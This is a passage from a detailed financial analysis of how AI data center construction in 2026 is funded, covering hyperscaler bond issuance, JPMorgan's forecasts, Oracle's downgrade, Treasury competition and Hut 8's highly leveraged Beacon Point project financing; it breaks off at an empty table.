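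JPMorgan's forecast can be tested the same way, using some assumptions that the bank did not publish. Suppose the hyperscalers' capex levels off after 2027, which gives the five-year total of $5.05 trillion calculated earlier. Suppose also that their operating cash flow is $700 billion in 2026 and $900 billion in each later year.

| 2026–2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capex | $5.05 trillion |
| Operating cash flow | $4.3 trillion |
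| Shortfall | $0.75 trillion |
| Investment-grade bonds in JPMorgan's forecast | $2.1 trillion |
| Borrowing beyond the shortfall | $1.35 trillion |

On these assumptions, hyperscalers would need only about a third of the investment-grade bonds to cover their cash shortfall. The other $1.35 trillion, or $270 billion a year, would have to go to dividends, buybacks, acquisitions, savings or the repayment of older debt, which would be a lot for companies already short of cash. Some of the bonds will come from other borrowers, and the shortfall will be larger if hyperscaler capex keeps rising after 2027.

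JPMorgan's figure of $1 trillion for internal cash is even harder to explain by a shortage, because the hyperscalers would generate more than that in about 14 months at the 2027 rate. Even allowing for payments to shareholders and spending unrelated to AI, the figure implies that the companies will hold back a lot of cash they could have spent on data centers. But the four with negative free cash flow are currently spending all the cash their businesses bring in and raising more. JPMorgan's November 2026 revision, which relies more on the companies' own cash, fits their recent results better.

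The right explanation depends on the company and is changing over time. Microsoft doesn't currently need to borrow for its capex, and Meta could cover its current shortfall from savings for years. Oracle and Amazon have to raise outside money if they stick to their plans, and Alphabet will be in the same position throughout 2027. Companies could also choose to cut capex, and a cut of a quarter would often eliminate the shortfall, but they would risk losing customers to competitors that kept building.

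### The financial case for debt

A company that needs outside money can sell shares or borrow. Suppose a hyperscaler wants $10 billion and can sell bonds that pay 5.5 percent interest, or $550 million a year. American companies can generally deduct interest from their taxable profit. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction saves about $115 million, so the debt costs about $435 million a year after tax.

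Shareholders take more risk than lenders and expect a higher return. If they expect 10 percent, the company has to earn about $1 billion a year on the new $10 billion to satisfy them, and it can't deduct dividends from its taxable income. Debt looks less than half as expensive, but this comparison somewhat understates its cost. More debt makes a company riskier to own, so its shareholders will want a higher return. The tax saving is also limited, because US law caps the interest that a large company can deduct in a year, and a company with little taxable profit saves less.

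Aldasoro and colleagues thought that selling shares might be neither timely nor cost-effective for AI companies, because share prices were volatile and new stock would dilute existing owners. Alphabet's sale in June is a strong counterexample. In October its shares fell nearly 13 percent, reducing its market value by more than $500 billion, which means the company was worth about $3.9 trillion before the fall. At that value, raising $84.8 billion dilutes existing shareholders' stakes by only about 2 percent. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise equity without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, although Phillips noted that it had announced no plans to do so.

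Still, investors may not welcome more sales like this. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quoted, blamed the fall in Alphabet's shares on its use of "shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Others blamed weak growth in its search business, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

A company that spends its savings also loses the interest they earn. A company with $10 billion in government bonds that pay 4.5 percent earns $450 million a year. If it keeps those bonds and borrows $10 billion at 5.5 percent, it pays $550 million a year in interest, for a net cost of $100 million before tax. In return, it has $10 billion available at short notice, and the cost is small for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter. JPMorgan's suspicion about why companies are borrowing makes sense on these numbers, as long as lenders keep charging the hyperscalers only a little more than they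 charge the government.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management made a similar case, calling bond financing "a rational decision, not a signal of financial strain". It noted that net debt was less than 5 percent of enterprise value at all but one of the companies it examined. Enterprise value is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its net debt, so the percentage would rise if share prices fell. Aliaga estimated that six hyperscalers could comfortably take on another $1.5 trillion in debt. The firm manages bond funds, so it has an interest in persuading investors that these bonds are safe.

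Debt also lets a company pay for an asset while the asset is earning money. If it borrows $10 billion at 5.5 percent and repays the loan in equal installments over 15 years, it pays about $1 billion a year. Most corporate bonds instead require interest each year and the full principal at the end, but the company can set aside money for the principal as the asset earns it. Aldasoro and colleagues gave this as a reason for AI companies to borrow, because data centers have a long economic life.

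The argument for borrowing is much stronger for buildings than for chips. About 75 percent of Microsoft's latest capex went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to Cailian Press. If a company buys such equipment with a 15-year bond, it may still owe most of the money when it has to buy replacements. Repaying the debt over five years would reduce that risk, but would take about $2.3 billion a year, including interest, for every $10 billion borrowed.

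How long chips last is uncertain, but Oracle has reported some encouraging evidence. Clay Magouyrk, one of its chief executives, said that Oracle rented out every GPU whose contract expired in the quarter to August again, at a price 20 percent higher than before, according to 龙. Most of those chips were at least four years old. But Oracle rented them out during a severe shortage of computing power, and prices could be very different once the industry has built more.

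### What changes when payments are fixed

A company that pays for construction from cash flow can stop building when business gets worse. Suppose it has $100 billion of operating cash flow and spends $80 billion on capex, and then its cash flow falls to $70 billion. It can cut capex to $50 billion and still have $20 billion left.

Now suppose the same company owes $300 billion at 5.5 percent, with a tenth of the debt falling due each year. It owes $16.5 billion of interest and $30 billion of principal. If its operations bring in $70 billion before interest, it has $23.5 billion left for capex. If it can sell new bonds to replace the ones falling due, it has $53.5 billion. How much the company can invest in a bad year therefore depends on whether investors will lend to it, and that is when they are most likely to hesitate or charge more.

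The interest looks manageable for the hyperscalers as a group. At 5.5 percent, the $2.1 trillion of investment-grade bonds in JPMorgan's forecast would cost about $115 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of the cash flow the bank expected for 2027. Microsoft could pay a good deal of interest and still have cash to spare, but Oracle's cash flow already falls short, and more interest would increase the shortfall.

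The companies also have limited room to cut capex because they have promised to deliver computing. By the autumn of 2026, customers had signed contracts for future services worth $677 billion with Microsoft, $664 billion with Oracle and $578 billion with Amazon's cloud business. Aliaga considers the order backlog a good sign for lenders because it was growing faster than capex at the three largest hyperscalers. But the companies can't collect most of the money without the data centers and chips to provide the services. Oracle expects to turn only about half of its backlog into revenue within three years, and it has to build much of the capacity before then.

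Aldasoro and colleagues warned that higher debt could amplify shocks and spread losses to lenders if AI earns less than companies expect. They also found that lenders charged about the same for this risk as for others, with an average spread of 6.2 percentage points on private credit loans to AI-related companies and 6.1 on loans to other companies. Share prices, however, implied that AI companies would earn exceptional returns. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. But lenders don't share in exceptional profits, so an ordinary spread could be reasonable for an AI company that is about as likely to default as any other.

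Aliaga expects capex growth to slow eventually, which would relieve the pressure on free cash flow and make the debt easier to service. This assumes that companies would slow down because they had built enough, while customers kept paying. If customers were instead canceling or failing to pay, cash flow would fall along with capex, but interest payments would stay the same.

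## Can the investment-grade bond market supply $2.1 trillion?

The investment-grade bond market can probably supply $2.1 trillion by the end of 2030. But investors have started to charge AI companies more, and JPMorgan has become less sure that lenders have room for so much debt. The forecast averages $420 billion a year over five years. JPMorgan's latest count of AI-related bond sales is $368 billion in 2026, so companies are already borrowing at close to that rate.

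### How $420 billion a year compares with the market

On 26 October 2026, companies' sales of US investment-grade bonds for the year reached $1.76 trillion by Bloomberg's count, breaking the record of about $1.75 trillion set during the pandemic borrowing boom of 2020 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about $2.1 trillion. JPMorgan expects AI infrastructure to take about the same amount from the market over five years, an average of $420 billion a year, or a fifth of the projected 2026 total.

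Some published totals for the market are larger because they cover more bonds. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, cites a figure of $1.9 trillion through August from the trade group SIFMA, which covers US corporate bonds, including high-yield ones. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, which may own bonds of the companies he writes about.

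Until 2025, the hyperscalers were minor borrowers. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* published data from the fund manager Vanguard comparing the hyperscalers' bond sales with the rest of the market.

| Year | Bonds sold by the five hyperscalers | Share of US investment-grade supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | 4% |
| 2021 | $41.7 billion | 4% |
| 2022 | $47.9 billion | 6% |
| 2023 | $17.2 billion | 2% |
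| 2024 | $20.1 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $93.3 billion | 6% |
| 2026, to 31 July | $132 billion | 11% |

JPMorgan's estimate averages $420 billion a year, 4.5 times what the hyperscalers sold in 2025. The hyperscalers would not have to sell all of it, since some data center developers also issue investment-grade bonds.

AI explains only part of the 2026 record, although Ehsan attributed the record to AI. A week before the record, sales for the year were about $1.7 trillion, roughly $380 billion (29 percent) more than at the same point in 2025. By Brill's count, the hyperscalers sold $158 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 and Nvidia sold $25 billion, together $90 billion more than the hyperscalers sold in all of 2025. Adding the $85 billion of data center project bonds that JPMorgan expected for 2026 brings the increase from AI to $175 billion, less than half of the total increase. Brill also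 mentions heavy borrowing to pay for mergers. The market has absorbed a lot of other new debt alongside the AI bonds, which is mildly encouraging for JPMorgan's forecast.

### What companies sold in 2026

Brill listed each hyperscaler's bond sales for the year as of 30 November.

| Company | In dollars | In foreign currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | About $36 billion | $99 billion |
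| Alphabet | $45 billion | About $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | None | None | None |
| **Total** | **$158 billion** | **$71 billion** | **$229 billion** |

Almost a third of the money came from bonds in foreign currencies, which appeal to lenders outside the US market. If that share holds and JPMorgan's $2.1 trillion includes such bonds, the dollar market would have to supply about $290 billion a year instead of $420 billion.

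JPMorgan raised its own figure for 2026 twice after June, but it also changed what it was counting.

| Date of estimate | Amount for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June | $250 billion | Hyperscaler bonds: $150 billion in the US and $100 billion abroad |
| August | $317 billion | Hyperscaler bonds, including about $85 billion for data center projects |
| November | $368 billion | Public high-grade bonds that pay for AI-related capex, from all companies |

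Without the $85 billion of project debt, the August estimate for the hyperscalers' own bonds is $232 billion, slightly lower than the June figure and close to the $229 billion Brill counted. If the June estimate left out project debt, the increase between June and August may have come entirely from that debt. The further $51 billion in November could be new debt sales by the hyperscalers' projects, or bonds from companies that the August figure excluded.

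Other banks' forecasts also differ in which debt they count. The growth rate reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) implies that Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue about $260 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast of more than $570 billion covers all kinds of AI-related debt worldwide, according to Japan Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

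JPMorgan's November figure is the best match for the $2.1 trillion, since both cover investment-grade borrowing for AI by all companies. If the $2.1 trillion counts all of 2026, and companies sell $368 billion of bonds that year and the $450 billion JPMorgan expects in 2027, they would have to sell about $1.28 trillion more over the following three years. That averages $427 billion a year, slightly less than in 2027. Sales could therefore stop growing after 2027 and still reach the forecast, as long as they stayed near that year's level through 2030.

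Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so they could need to borrow less from 2028. If he is right, companies may not need to raise the full $2.1 trillion in the bond market.

### Who buys the bonds

Most buyers of investment-grade bonds are institutions. Life insurers and pension funds have to make payments decades from now, so they like bonds that pay a fixed income for 20 or 30 years. Brill writes that these bonds were relatively scarce at the start of 2026, until technology companies and companies making acquisitions sold a lot of them.

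Many institutions limit how much they lend to one company. Suppose an insurer with a $100 billion bond portfolio limits each borrower to 2 percent of it. The insurer can own up to $2 billion of Amazon's bonds. After that, it can't buy more at any yield unless its portfolio grows, some of its Amazon bonds mature, or it raises the limit. A company that borrows ten times as much as before will reach many of these limits, even if its credit is excellent.

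Money from maturing bonds will fund less of this borrowing than usual. Banks constantly repay bonds, and investors can put that money into the banks' new ones. But few hyperscaler bonds are due soon, as Tiarsmith (2026) pointed out in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, so hyperscalers' new bond sales depend mostly on money that investors have not lent them before.

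Index funds work differently, because they hold bonds in proportion to an index of the market. The iShares iBoxx investment-grade fund, for example, holds about $30 billion. If heavy borrowing raises an AI company's weight in the index from 2 to 3 percent, the fund has to increase its holding of that company's bonds from $600 million to $900 million. Unless investors put new money into the fund, its managers have to raise the extra $300 million by selling other companies' bonds.

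Estimates of AI's share of the investment-grade market depend heavily on which companies are counted. In September 2026, six hyperscalers made up about 5 percent of the US investment-grade index, double their share two years earlier, 智通财经 reported. Technology as a whole was roughly 10 percent in late 2025, up from less than 2 percent in 2005, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. In October 2025, JPMorgan counted 75 AI-related companies, including utilities, that together made up 14 percent, more than the 11.7 percent for US banks, Bloomberg reported.

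Other investors care mainly about the total yield. In late October, the US government paid about 5 percent to borrow for ten years, so at recent spreads a typical investment-grade company would have paid about 5.8 percent. Brill reports that investment-grade yields are higher than they were for about 80 percent of the past decade, and that this keeps buyers interested even though spreads are narrow.

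### How Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds

Nvidia's bond sale in June 2026 illustrates how a large company borrows in this market and how much investors were willing to lend at the time. On 15 June, the company began offering its first bonds since 2021. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021 seeks $20bn+* that Nvidia wanted to raise at least $20 billion, in seven parts with different maturities. This let it borrow both from funds that wanted their money back in two years and from insurers that wanted 30 years of income.

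Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley ran Nvidia's bond sale. In such a sale, banks collect orders from investors at a proposed spread, and if orders exceed the amount on offer, they can reduce the spread, sell more bonds, or both. Early discussions of Nvidia's ten-year notes centered on a spread of about 75 basis points. Investors then ordered $85 billion of bonds across the sale's seven parts, more than four times the original target. The banks cut the ten-year spread to about 50 basis points and increased the sale to $25 billion, 金融界 reported, citing the Financial Times for the spreads. The lower spread saves Nvidia $2.5 million a year for every $1 billion of ten-year notes.

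NVIDIA set the final terms the same day. Its *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026) lists interest rates from 4.25 percent on notes due in 2028 to 5.625 percent on notes due in 2056. The ten-year notes pay 4.95 percent, which implies that the government was paying about 4.45 percent.

Nvidia had $13.2 billion in cash in April, so it wasn't short of money. Dina described the $25 billion bond sale as mainly a way to refinance older debt, but the company had only $8.5 billion of older notes, which could account for at most about a third of the sale. People close to the deal told the press that Nvidia mostly wanted to establish a benchmark, meaning a set of bonds that trade often enough for everyone to see what lenders charge the company.

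The orders are weaker evidence of the market's capacity than they seem. Investors who expect to receive only part of what they request often ask for more than they want. Nvidia was also unusually attractive because it earns huge profits from selling chips. Unlike the hyperscalers, which issue bonds repeatedly, it had borrowed so little that few investors could have been near their limits on holding its debt.

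JPMorgan helped run this sale and sent its $4.1 trillion forecast to clients the next day. Its strategists were writing when demand for AI bonds looked very strong, though nothing suggests that the sale influenced the forecast.

### The summer of 2026

Demand weakened within weeks. Some hyperscalers' spreads rose by 15 basis points, and 金融界 reported that JPMorgan had noted poor trading in new bonds from Amazon and SpaceX, the rocket company with an AI division.

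SpaceX's bonds give an idea of what investors lost. The investment blog post *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026) put the yield on the company's 30-year debt at 7.3 percent in early August. The highest interest rate on the bonds SpaceX sold in June was 6.65 percent. If that is the rate on the 30-year bonds, those bought for $100 in June were worth about $92 in August. Rising government yields, which lower the price of all long-term bonds, would have caused part of that loss.

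Losses like this make the next sale harder. John Briggs of the investment bank Natixis told Ehsan's publication, 24/7 Wall St., that investors become less interested in new AI bonds when the ones they own are falling in value. They also have a reason to wait if they expect more bonds to be sold soon. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that credit strategists were worried about how little warning AI companies gave before selling bonds.

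By September, investors were cautious about AI companies' bonds but competed for almost everyone else's, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete a sale in August, meaning its new bonds paid noticeably more than its existing ones. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said companies borrowing to pay for pharmaceutical and insurance acquisitions had needed to offer little or no concession.

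The fund managers in that report objected to how much hyperscalers were borrowing and how unpredictably, though they weren't worried about defaults. Some were reconsidering how much of a portfolio they would put into a single company. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory also complained that investors couldn't see what return hyperscalers would earn on their spending.

A similar episode in late 2025 did no lasting damage. Meta sold about $30 billion of bonds in one sale, more than a fifth of investment-grade sales so far that month, and technology companies' spreads had widened from 69 basis points in mid-August to 88. J.P. Morgan Asset Management treated the widening as a temporary effect of very large deals and an opportunity to buy. Hyperscalers then sold more bonds in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

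### Oracle's downgrade

Oracle's problems are more serious, because investors do worry about its ability to repay. In July 2026 S&P lowered its rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. S&P's reasons included rising capex, an uncertain path to profit and heavy dependence on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026).

S&P had raised its forecast of Oracle's capex for the fiscal year to May 2027 from $60 billion to between $90 billion and $95 billion, and its forecast of the company's cash shortfall from $24 billion to $42 billion, according to TMTPost's *标普下调甲骨文评级至BBB-，距离垃圾级仅一步之遥*. S&P gave the rating a stable outlook, meaning it didn't expect to cut the rating again soon.

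Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reported that investors were already pricing Oracle's bonds closer to junk. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued that S&P's own figures supported a lower rating.

Another downgrade would move Oracle's bonds out of the investment-grade indexes. Index funds would have to sell them, and so would some insurers and pension funds with limits on high-yield debt. They would all be selling at about the same time, into the smaller high-yield market.

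Oracle's results have since been somewhat better than S&P feared. Its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in the quarter to August, or about minus $22 billion at an annual rate. That is roughly half the shortfall S&P expected, though early payments from customers probably helped. Investors don't seem reassured. In October, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost close to 300 basis points a year, or $3 million for every $100 million of debt. If lenders recovered 40 percent of their money in a default, that price would imply a roughly one-in-five chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for their expected losses.

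JPMorgan was more optimistic. In August it still recommended holding more of Oracle's bonds than their share of the market, and its strategist Erica Spear said the bank was prepared to be patient.

If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, the direct loss would be a small part of the $2.1 trillion forecast. The company sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026, and five years at that rate would come to $125 billion, or 6 percent of the total. But Oracle also rents data centers that other companies build with borrowed money. JPMorgan had identified seven further data center projects that might sell investment-grade bonds, and it expected four of them to come from Oracle's work with OpenAI. A junk rating for Oracle could make those projects' bonds harder to sell.

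### Is there room for another $1.7 trillion?

In August, JPMorgan's analysts responded to worries about supply, writing that spreads had widened because investors were "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance" and that insurers had not reached their limits for individual hyperscalers. They estimated that the hyperscalers could sell about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt before investors became more concerned about concentration, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*.

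The bank's distinction between price and capacity makes sense for the strongest companies. If spreads were 15 basis points wider on the whole $2.1 trillion, borrowers would pay about $3 billion more in interest each year. A spread increase of one percentage point would add $21 billion a year. That is about 2 percent of the $900 billion of operating cash flow that JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers to generate in 2027, so higher spreads alone are unlikely to stop them from borrowing.

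The $1.7 trillion is harder to accept without knowing what level of concentration JPMorgan had in mind. In October 2025, $1.2 trillion of AI-related debt was 14 percent of JPMorgan's index, so the whole index was worth about $8.6 trillion. Six hyperscalers that together made up 5 percent of an index that size would owe about $430 billion. If they added $1.7 trillion and nobody else borrowed more, they would owe about $2.1 trillion of a $10.3 trillion index, or about 21 percent.

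Six companies would then have a much larger share of the market than all US banks had in 2025. The real share would be lower because other companies will also borrow more and a dollar index excludes bonds in foreign currencies. JPMorgan also noted that the high-grade market was less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles. Still, investors who were already rethinking their limits when the share was 5 percent may act before it reaches 21 percent.

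The estimate also falls slightly short of the forecast. Companies had sold roughly $300 billion of AI-related bonds by the end of August, which leaves about $1.8 trillion of the $2.1 trillion still to sell. Developers and other companies could sell the $100 billion the estimate doesn't cover, and hyperscalers will repay some old bonds, which makes room for new ones. But there isn't much margin if spending exceeds JPMorgan's forecast.

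By November, JPMorgan had become more cautious. 中财网 reported that the bank thought debt markets were nearing their capacity, which was one reason it expected hyperscalers to pay for more of the construction with their own cash. The comment was about debt markets in general, and the bank still expected AI-related sales of investment-grade bonds to grow in 2027. But the comment is hard to reconcile with the $1.7 trillion of room that JPMorgan had found less than four months earlier.

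Prices in the wider market show no sign of a limit so far. At the end of November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread at just under 80 basis points and wrote that heavy supply had not affected the broader market. But the price of default insurance on the AI companies Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reached record highs in October, according to Ehsan.

Brill's own plans may be the most useful evidence, because he decides where a large fund manager's money goes. He is holding money back because he expects AI companies to offer better yields as they compete for lenders. If other investors do the same, the companies will still raise the money, but at higher interest rates. Brill still regards hyperscalers as strong borrowers. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. This measure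 makes companies that must keep replacing chips look stronger than they are, because it leaves out the cost of wear and obsolescence.

### Does AI borrowing compete with the US Treasury?

The US Treasury also sells long-term bonds to insurers and pension funds, so heavy borrowing by either AI companies or the government could raise interest rates for the other. In September, press reports attributed a comparison of their borrowing to Michael Cembalest, chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Tiarsmith wrote that debt from the five hyperscalers and Nvidia equaled about 68 percent of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing in 2026.

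Cembalest's published paper, *Rear Window* (2026), estimates the share at a lower 50 percent. The scale of its chart stops at 60 percent, so the chart couldn't show 68 percent.

Both versions start from about $320 billion of debt issued by the six companies in 2026, including debt from special-purpose vehicles whose data center leases the companies guarantee. Cembalest then converted the long-term part of this debt into ten-year equivalents, which adjust for how strongly a bond's price reacts to interest rates. If yields rise from 5 to 6 percent, a ten-year bond loses about 7 percent of its value and a 30-year bond about 14 percent. A billion dollars of 30-year bonds therefore counts as nearly $2 billion of ten-year bonds. The conversion is sensible because a long bond uses up more of investors' willingness to bear interest rate risk.

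| | Tiarsmith's article | Cembalest's paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' long-term debt, in ten-year equivalents | $303 billion | $310 billion |
| Share of new long-term Treasury borrowing | 68% | 50% |
| Implied Treasury borrowing | $446 billion | $620 billion |

The last row is calculated from the other two. The estimates of AI debt are almost the same, so nearly all the difference comes from the Treasury's side. Cembalest may have corrected an early version of the paper. The paper is dated 1 September, but the chart's source line is dated 2 September, and Tiarsmith's article appeared on 10 September. Whatever the reason for the difference, 50 percent is the figure to use.

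The 68 percent figure has also become less precise as others have repeated it. Mark's late October headline, *Hyperscaler debt issuance in 2026 is almost 70% of Treasury Bond Issuance* (2026), omits that the comparison covers only long-term borrowing. Traders use "Treasury bond" for the government's longest-term debt, but many readers would take it to mean everything the Treasury borrows, which is far more.

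The 50 percent figure may compare net Treasury borrowing with gross borrowing by the companies. The chart's note describes the calculation as a net change, so the Treasury figure appears to subtract debt that the government repaid, while Cembalest describes the companies' figure as issuance. The difference matters little for the hyperscalers, which have few bonds to repay, but Nvidia was planning to refinance some of its notes. The percentage also rises when the Treasury adds less long-term debt. In August the Treasury announced that it would buy back at least $11 billion a month of its 10- to 30-year bonds, up from $5 billion, and pay for them by borrowing for shorter periods or using its cash.

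Interest rates also depend on how much debt investors already hold. The Treasury has $5.8 trillion of outstanding debt that matures in more than ten years. The AI companies' new long-term debt equals at most about 5 percent of that, so its effect on government yields is probably much smaller than a figure of 50 percent suggests.

Cembalest wrote only that hyperscalers "may be causing a supply-demand issue" for long-term debt. He listed this third among the Treasury's difficulties, after strong economic growth and the government's own deficits. His colleague Stephanie Aliaga thought the worry about too few buyers was exaggerated, and 智通财经 attributed the rise in yields mainly to inflation and the prospect of higher central bank rates. In October, the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.31 to 5 percent during the three weeks when corporate bond sales approached their record. That fall would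 be surprising if AI borrowing were the main influence on yields, though many things move them over a few weeks.

Rising government yields have increased AI companies' borrowing costs more than wider spreads have. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 55 basis points between Nvidia's sale in June and late October, while some hyperscalers' spreads widened by 15 basis points over the summer. On $2.1 trillion of bonds, an extra 55 basis points would cost borrowers about $11.6 billion a year.

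## How can a data center be built with 85 percent borrowed money?

A developer with weak credit can borrow most of the cost of a data center if a tenant with strong credit has already agreed to rent it, because lenders count on the rent for repayment. Even so, the average loan-to-cost ratio JPMorgan reported in June, more than 85 percent, is high. Van Nieuwerburgh thought borrowing on data center buildings and power equipment was often 70 to 80 percent, in line with ordinary property and project lending.

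Hut 8's Beacon Point campus in Texas had an even higher ratio, 95 percent. Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion in June 2026 for the first phase. The company is a cryptocurrency miner that is shifting to data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), and it is small for a project of this size. MarketBeat's *Hut 8 Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reported that it lost $253 million in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $71 million, mainly because its digital assets fell in value. Analysts expected its digital infrastructure business to bring in only $5 million in all of 2026, Verma and Mohanty (2026) wrote.

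### Land and power

Hut 8 (2026) said on its second-quarter earnings call that it first finds power, then secures a site and a grid connection, signs a tenant, raises the money and builds.

The owners usually pay at the start, because the project has no tenant and may never get one, which leaves lenders little to rely on. At River Bend, a similar project in Louisiana, Hut 8 had put in at least $184 million before it sold any bonds. It recovered that amount when the bond sale closed.

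Hut 8 has an agreement with the utility AEP Texas to connect 1,000 megawatts at Beacon Point. It originally planned to supply the power to an affiliate that mines bitcoin, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026). That plan gave the site a use if no AI company wanted it, which limited how much Hut 8 could lose on the early work. But lenders probably would not have lent $4.25 billion for bitcoin mining.

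### The lease

In May 2026 Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease for 352 megawatts of computing capacity. Hut 8 says the tenant, which it hasn't named, has a credit rating of AA- or higher.

The lease is triple-net, meaning the tenant also pays taxes, insurance and maintenance, so the landlord can use almost all the rent to repay debt. Hut 8 expects net operating income (rent minus running costs) to average $655 million a year. That comes to $9.8 billion over 15 years, the full value of the lease, so the company expects to pay almost none of the running costs itself.

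The law firm Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) argues that rating such a bond amounts to rating the lease. The tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent set the highest rating the bond can get. Other lease terms can keep the rating below that limit, for example by letting the tenant leave early without cause or transfer the lease to a financially weaker company. Rating agencies count little or none of the rent from renewals the tenant can decline, so rent from the first term has to repay most or all of the debt.

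Beacon Point DC LLC, a special-purpose subsidiary of Hut 8, owes the notes, and investors have no claim on Hut 8 itself. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the terms of the River Bend notes, which restrict that project's subsidiary from borrowing more, running unrelated businesses or changing the lease. If the lease ends in certain ways, the subsidiary must offer to buy back the notes at face value, but without a tenant it would have little money to do so. Clifford Chance recommends that any right to end a lease early come with a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt.

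Hut 8's two bonds suggest how much the tenant matters. River Bend's tenant is Fluidstack, an AI cloud company without a credit rating, and a hyperscaler guarantees its rent. Investors accepted a spread of 165 basis points over Treasuries at Beacon Point, 20 less than at River Bend about six weeks earlier, which saves $8.5 million a year on $4.25 billion. Clifford Chance thinks investors were probably rewarding Beacon Point's stronger lease, but notes that the timing and the protections against construction problems also differed.

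### Construction

Hut 8 sold one set of notes to finance the data center both during and after construction, instead of taking out a construction loan and replacing it with long-term debt later. Investors are therefore taking the risk that the building will be late or cost too much.

The $4.25 billion of notes covers 95 percent of the cost, so the total cost is about $4.47 billion and the owners' share is about $224 million. Since 95 percent is rounded, the owners' share could be anywhere from $200 million to $250 million. River Bend had about the same ratio of debt to cost, which Hut 8's lawyers at Milbank (2026) called a record for this kind of bond.

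The total is $12.7 million per megawatt of computing capacity, much too little to include AI chips, so the tenant presumably pays for them.

Moody's rated the notes Baa2, equivalent to BBB, which is five steps below the lowest rating the tenant could have. Most of the gap is probably because the building is unfinished. Investors have to rely on the builder as well as the tenant, and a Hut 8 executive acknowledged on the earnings call that the company had not yet delivered a project on this scale. Hut 8 negotiated a multibillion-dollar construction agreement with the engineering company Jacobs. The law firm Clifford Chance says the financing uses a guaranteed maximum price, which generally makes the contractor responsible for costs above an agreed limit.

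The rating agency KBRA (2026) described such protections more fully when it rated $14 billion of notes for a campus in Michigan. Oracle has leased the entire campus, has to start paying rent on a fixed date, and can't cancel because of late delivery. About 12.4 percent of the budget is set aside for unexpected costs, while replacing the contractor would cost an estimated 7 to 13 percent of the guaranteed price.

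That last protection is especially valuable when the owners have put in little money. The Beacon Point notes pay 6.129 percent, or about $260 million a year. If the rent started a year late and nobody compensated Hut 8, the extra interest would exceed the $224 million the owners put in. Hut 8 used part of the proceeds to set up reserves for debt payments, which would cover some of the payments during a delay. It expects to hand over the first data hall in the third quarter of 2027.

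### Completion and refinancing

Developers can often borrow on better terms once a data center is finished and the tenant is paying, because lenders no longer have to worry about construction. Lenders then rely on the rent, and on the value of the building if the rent stops. The data center company QTS, for example, borrowed $3.25 billion against 12 finished data centers leased to investment-grade hyperscalers. KBRA rated those loans A+, four steps above the Michigan notes, partly because Oracle, the Michigan tenant, has weaker credit than most hyperscalers.

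Beacon Point shouldn't need refinancing, because its notes are fully amortizing. Hut 8 will repay the principal in installments by 2042 and won't owe a large sum at the end (Hut 8, 2026). The River Bend notes work the same way, with installments every six months from May 2028 to November 2042.

The rent at Beacon Point rises by 3 percent a year, so a lease worth $9.8 billion over 15 years starts at about $527 million a year. The table is based on the assumption that Hut 8 repays the notes in 15 equal annual payments, each including interest. The company's actual schedule may be different.

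| | First year | Last year | 15-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $527 million | $797 million | $9.8 billion |
| Payments on the notes | $441 million | $441 million | $6.6 billion |
| Left for the owners | $86 million | $356 million | $3.2 billion |

In the first year, rent would be 1.19 times the debt payments, a figure lenders call the debt service coverage ratio. KBRA expected the ratio to average 1.14 at the Michigan campus, so a drop in income of about 12 percent would leave too little to pay the debt. An ordinary landlord with many short leases could easily lose that much. Lenders accept the small margin because they expect a highly rated tenant to pay in full for 15 years.

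The owners of Beacon Point could receive $3.2 billion, before tax and overheads, on an investment of $224 million. They therefore have more to lose than their small amount of equity suggests, and a strong reason to finish the project even if it goes somewhat over budget.

### How far value can fall

Suppose the first phase of Beacon Point is worth what it cost to build. The table shows how far its value would have to fall to wipe out the owners' equity at three levels of borrowing.

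| Loan-to-cost ratio | Debt | Owners' money | Fall that wipes out the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
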